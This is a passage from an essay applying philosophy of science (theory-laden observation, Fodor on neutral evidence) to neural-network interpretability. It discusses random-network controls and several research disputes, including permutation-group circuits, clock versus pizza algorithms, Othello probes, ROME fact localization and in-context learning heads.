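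Votsis (2010), in *Making Contact with Observations*, argues that theories can imply data as well as phenomena if one adds suitable auxiliary assumptions. His example is the discovery of Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to disturb the orbit of Uranus, and predicted a longitude of 326°0′. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet at 326°57′, less than one degree away. Newton's theory does not describe bright dots in telescopes, but astronomers also assumed that a large planet would appear as one, and without that assumption Galle would not have known what to look for.

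This is a good objection to any claim that theories *never* predict data, but it works less well for the melting point of lead. Votsis starts from the value that theory predicts, derives the means that would be good estimates of it, and then derives all the sets of readings that would produce those means. The actual reading belongs to at least one of these sets. The theory thus implies a very long statement of the form "either this reading or that one or another", which hardly predicts 327.9.

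Votsis also points out that data can bear on two theories without helping anyone choose between them. When Priestley and Lavoisier heated iron, both obtained a black powder. Priestley identified it as iron calx and Lavoisier as iron oxide, and each could connect the powder to his theory with his own auxiliary assumption.

If researchers use a complete list of the network's weights as the auxiliary assumption, the weights and the prompt imply exactly 0.35 with or without the hypothesis about the head. A match between the computed and recorded values therefore confirms that the software works, but doesn't support the claim that the head copies names. To test that claim, researchers need a prediction that depends on it. For example, they might predict that the effect will follow the right name when they swap the two names in the sentence, and will disappear in sentences that contain no names.

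### Patterns that also appear in untrained networks

A pattern that recurs on every new set of prompts may still come from the text or the network's architecture rather than from anything the network learned. The Cambridge group exposed a similar mistake by blocking the source and checking whether observers still reported flashes. Interpretability researchers can run a comparable check by repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for attribution scores.

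Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained autoencoders on the residual stream of several versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn so that each matrix kept its original mean and variance
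- a model randomised in the same way except for its token embeddings, the table of starting vectors
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of the starting vector every time a token occurred

A larger language model then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score a label, the team gave that model the label and passages with some words marked, and asked whether the marked words activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest model.

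The control suggests that the high scores come from the consistency of the input vectors. In a randomised network, a word still starts from the same vector each time it occurs, and random layers can preserve enough of this regularity for a latent to detect the word. In the control, the vector changes every time, so there is nothing consistent to detect. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. The labelling model's description of this latent began with nouns for people who train others, although the network had never been trained and so could not have learned that meaning.

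A good average score is therefore evidence that labels predict where latents are active, but not that the latents capture anything the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones. They also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the average score had missed. In the trained model the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. In the randomised models, latents mostly responded to one word or a few.

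*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises this kind of test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. With a significance threshold of 5 percent, 200 independent tests will give about ten positive results when there is nothing to find. The paper reproduces the mistake using 300 sentences from film reviews and a BERT model with random weights. Several components of the model's activations appeared to correlate with whether a review was positive.

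Correcting for the number of tests removes errors of that kind. It does not help if a pattern is real but has nothing to do with training. For this, the paper proposes to analyse B randomised networks in the same way as the trained one and compute:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. A single match raises p to 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

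The paper applies the test to probes, using 100 random networks for each of three tasks.

| What the probe predicts | Model | What the random networks keep | Result for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | The architecture | Every layer beats guessing, but none is distinguishable from the random networks |
| Part of speech | BERT | The architecture | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
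| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | The architecture and the token embeddings | The last layers clearly beat the random networks |

The results for film reviews show that a simple probe can find much of the information about sentiment in random mixtures of the words, not that BERT carries none. The geographical task makes this easier to see, because the random networks kept the trained embeddings. A probe could explain about 45 percent of the variation in the places' coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, which is evidence that they add something to the geography already in the embeddings. Someone who had compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed all the geographical information to the trained layers.

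Controls test different things depending on which parts of the network they randomise. Randomising the layers but keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the layers contribute, while randomising the embeddings too also removes what they had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained model, and recommends that researchers report which one they chose. It also calls the test a low bar. A pattern that passes is unlikely to have arisen without training, but several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

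For the attention head, a fully random network would be too easy a comparison. It has no preference for the right name, so removing one of its heads cannot weaken that preference, and almost any head that matters in the trained model would pass the test. A stricter control would add random vectors to the trained model's residual stream at the same place, each the same length as the change the ablation makes. If these also lowered the preference by about 0.4, the original result would show how sensitive the model is to disturbance at that point, and researchers would still lack evidence that the head copies names.

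## Disputes in which rival interpretations faced the same readings

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that training produced a pattern, but it can't show which of two explanations of that pattern is right. Fodor's account of scientific consensus suggests a test for evidence meant to settle that question. People who hold the rival explanations should be able to agree on which experiment is relevant and how to describe its result. Fodor thought that anyone who denied that neutral observation can settle disputes would probably have to say that coherence, convention or "mere consensus" settles them.

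Researchers with full access to a neural network have reached conflicting conclusions, even though rival teams can record the same numbers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a theory to complexity, not to anything hidden.

### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

A permutation reorders a set of items, and applying one permutation after another gives a third, called their product. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to compute these products and proposed an algorithm to explain how it did so. The algorithm uses a *representation* in the algebraic sense, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that the product of two permutations' matrices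 is the matrix of their product.

1. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, the output score is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab.

Two representations, "sign" and "standard", explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the output scores. The sign representation records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

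Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and concluded that the network multiplies no matrices except the single numbers of the sign representation. On their account, most neurons check where the product sends particular items. The permutations that move item 5 to position 1, for example, form a set called a coset.

A neuron modelled on one of their examples takes input from two permutations. The first moves item 5 to position k, and the second moves whatever is in position j to position 1. The first contributes 2k − 6 and the second 6 − 2j, so the total input is 2(k − j). This is zero exactly when k = j, which is when the product moves item 5 to position 1. A ReLU passes on positive totals, and a partner neuron with the signs reversed handles negative ones. If either neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that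 moves item 5 to position 1. Checking all 25 combinations of item and position is enough to identify any permutation.

Stander and colleagues accepted that the output scores followed Chughtai's pattern, but explained it differently. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of items that ab and c send to the same position, minus 1. The trace is 1 if they agree on two items and 4 if they agree on all five. A network that only counted agreements would produce the same pattern of scores, so the 84.8 percent doesn't favour either account.

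The teams disagreed about the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues reported recovering the matrices ρ(ab) from its activations almost exactly, while Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication there beyond the sign representation. Both findings could be right, because recovering a matrix from activations doesn't show that the network obtained it by multiplying two others.

To test their account, Stander and colleagues altered the trained networks in ways that should have predictable effects on coset neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53, where 50 + 5 gives 2. Because 53 is prime, this task has no useful cosets. The table compares the average accuracies.

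| Change to the network | Multiplying permutations | Adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Everyone can describe these results in the same way, but they are poor evidence for cosets if networks without cosets produce the same results. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions from the specific operation that a component supposedly performs. They give the example of a song region in the zebra finch brain. Suddenly silencing it disrupts singing at once, which on its own would make the region look indispensable, but the birds recover from permanent damage to it.

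### A proof as the deciding test

Wu and colleagues also found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices of the standard representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors, much as turning a tetrahedron shuffles its corners. Each neuron's input weights depend on one of these vectors. Such weights combine entries of one representation's matrices, as Chughtai described, and are constant on cosets, as Stander described. Wu and colleagues proved that only weights of this form fit both descriptions.

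The new account also describes how the neurons work together. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the standard representation, which has five vectors, needs 25 neurons. Another representation has matrices of the same size but needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons. This explains why networks learn the standard representation more often, which had puzzled Chughtai's team.

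Wu and colleagues then tested explanations by turning them into guarantees about accuracy:

1. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates a margin by which the idealised network's correct answer beats every other answer.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

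If the margin is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network is certain to be right. If the limit is 8, the network may still be right, but the explanation doesn't guarantee it. A false explanation cannot raise the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy, so a sceptic can accept the result without accepting the explanation.

Across 100 networks, running every input pair gave an average accuracy of 100 percent and took 2.20 seconds per network. The new explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 percent and took 0.75 seconds. The coset explanation gave no guarantee of accuracy for any network. Wu and colleagues reported no figure for Chughtai's explanation, which does not specify how the ReLUs multiply the matrices.

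The guarantees averaged 50.4 percent, but they were near 100 percent for about half of the networks and 0 for most others. In 45 percent of the networks, the team could see by inspection that the weights departed from the new explanation. The average guarantee for the other networks was 91.7 percent.

The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions in doing so may have been too pessimistic. But the zero does count against the claim by Stander's team that they had completely reverse engineered the network.

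### The clock and the pizza

In a related dispute, the second team reanalysed the first team's own networks. The task was addition modulo 59. Networks learn to place each number a on a circle at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/59, where f is a whole number. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues proposed two ways in which networks then combine a and b:

- **Clock:** add the angles, which gives the point (cos(θₐ + θ_b), sin(θₐ + θ_b)).
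- **Pizza:** add the two points, which gives (cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

"The Clock and the Pizza" argues that networks with ordinary trainable attention learn the clock algorithm, and that networks whose attention is fixed to weight both numbers equally learn the pizza algorithm. Clock points are all at distance 1 from the centre, so they trace a circle. A pizza point is at distance 2|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|, where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the input numbers a and b on a circle. This distance ranges from 2 when a = b to almost 0 when the numbers are on opposite sides, so pizza points fill a disc.

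Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong's public files. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted the inputs to one group in each network. Both plots showed a filled disc. Both groups also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong's team had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza network.

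They backed this up with a theorem. If each neuron's input is the sum of one wave in a and one in b, then under certain symmetry conditions the points must form a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and cannot form the clock's circle. Whether a network meets those conditions has to be measured, and the team reports that trained networks overwhelmingly do. Zhong's team had used summary scores to separate clocks from pizzas, so the two teams disagreed about how to summarise the activations, and anyone with the files could check both summaries.

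*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) connects modular addition with the permutation networks by introducing "approximate cosets", which can exist where exact cosets do not. If this looser concept is sound, Wu's networks for addition modulo 53 are a less decisive control, because they might be using something like cosets.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

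In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs and flipping their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board, and tested whether it tracked the state of the board. They trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes were highly accurate, but linear probes did poorly. The obvious interpretation was that the network represented the board, but not along directions in activation space.

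In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes then worked.

A simplified case shows how the same activations can produce both results. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. Suppose the network stores m and t along two separate directions. Black discs appear at (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them and a linear probe for black fails. A non-linear probe succeeds because it can in effect multiply m by t.

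The finding that linear probes for black and white do poorly still holds, but Nanda and colleagues overturned the inference that the network doesn't represent the board linearly. That claim covers every possible set of labels, so failure with one set couldn't establish it, and they refuted it by succeeding with another. Kuhn's Aristotelian and Galileo would have recorded different quantities from the same pendulum, whereas Nanda's team could calculate the new labels from the same games, and Li's team had published its work openly.

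Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information their probes detected. They found that they could control its behaviour accurately just by adding vectors for "mine" and "yours" to the activations. The simplicity of this method was new, but Li's team had already steered the network in some situations by editing its board representation, so successful steering alone didn't favour one vocabulary over the other.

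Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99 percent accuracy in recovering the board without supervision and found that the models had learned similar board features. Li's and Nanda's teams already agreed that such models represent the board, and these results strengthen the case for that.

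### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a language model stores facts. They added noise to the subject of a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then restored activations one place at a time. Restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the subject's last token, was especially effective at recovering the correct answer. They concluded that these layers store facts, and built ROME, a method that edits facts by altering the weights of one such layer.

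ROME's success seemed to confirm the location, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the success of edits was essentially unrelated to the tracing results. If facts were easiest to change where tracing finds them, an edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact traced to layer 6 than for one traced to layer 18. Instead, edits in layers 4 to 9 worked well, although tracing often placed the facts elsewhere. The pattern held for other localisation methods, editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

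An edit can change a model's answer even at a layer that does not store the relevant fact. Suppose a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Layer 6 adds 4 to the residual stream in favour of "Paris", while layer 12 stores nothing about the tower and adds nothing for either city. If an engineer edits layer 12 to add 10 in favour of "Rome", the model answers "Rome" by a margin of 6.

Both sides could accept the tracing effects and the success rates of the edits. The questionable assumption linking the two was that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Without that assumption, ROME's success neither supports nor refutes Meng's claim about storage. Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to locate information. Their result settles the practical question of whether engineers should use tracing to choose a layer to edit. Whether the middle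 layers "store" the fact depends partly on what storing means, and more measurements of the same two kinds won't decide that.

### Two measures with one name

A more recent dispute concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model can answer "small". Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that *induction heads* are mainly responsible. When the current token has appeared earlier in the prompt, these attention heads raise the probability of the token that followed it. Other researchers later found *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task. Adding these outputs to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make it perform the task.

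Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of each kind with averages, then measured the models' accuracy on 19 tasks, giving ten examples of each task. Removing either kind lowered accuracy, but removing function-vector heads lowered it more, especially in larger models.

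Some heads scored highly on both measures, so the team repeated the experiment without removing those heads. When they removed induction heads but spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

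The two kinds of head weren't fully distinct. The top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so a defender of induction heads could argue that the function-vector heads that remained still did some induction. But the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score, and removing them did little harm. This asymmetry is good evidence that function-vector heads matter more for accuracy on such tasks.

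Olsson's measurements could still be correct. Her team defined in-context learning as the difference between how well a model predicts the 50th and the 500th token of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. They attribute much of the apparent contradiction to using one name for two abilities, and suggest calling Olsson's measure "token-loss difference". Model size also contributed. Olsson's team had studied small models, and in the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy.

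### How the disputes moved

| Dispute | What both sides could accept | Where an assumption entered | What changed the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Weights, output scores and the results of interventions | What would count as explaining them | A third explanation and a proof of accuracy |
| Clock and pizza | The published networks | How to summarise a group of neurons | A new analysis of the same networks, with a theorem |
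| Othello | Activations and probe results | Which labels to give the probes | A new vocabulary |
| Stored facts | Tracing effects and the success of edits | That a fact is easiest to edit where it is stored | A comparison of the two measurements |
| In-context learning | The effects of removing heads on each measure | That both measures captured one ability | New ablations and separate names |

The disputes mostly pass the second half of Fodor's test because the opposing sides could describe the results in the same terms. The main exception is the hidden layer of the permutation network, though even there the teams disagreed about what the network computes, not about the activations.

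Agreeing on which experiment was relevant was harder. In each case, a later team chose the deciding test, and none of these papers describes rivals agreeing on one in advance. Stander's interventions and Meng's successful edits both looked relevant until further experiments showed that the same results could occur even if the explanations were false. The experiment on Stander's explanation used networks without cosets, and the one on Meng's used facts that had been traced to other parts of the network.

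Still, repeatable tests, rather than mere consensus, decided these cases. Anyone can relabel the Othello boards or rerun Wu's program, whatever they believe about the network. A sceptic has to assume the least to accept the proof, but proof is also the hardest method to extend. Wu's team could check its guarantees against all 14,400 possible inputs, and nobody can check every possible input to a language model. New labels are easy to test at any scale, but someone has to think of them first, and nothing in the activations directly showed Li's team that "mine" and "yours" were the labels to try.
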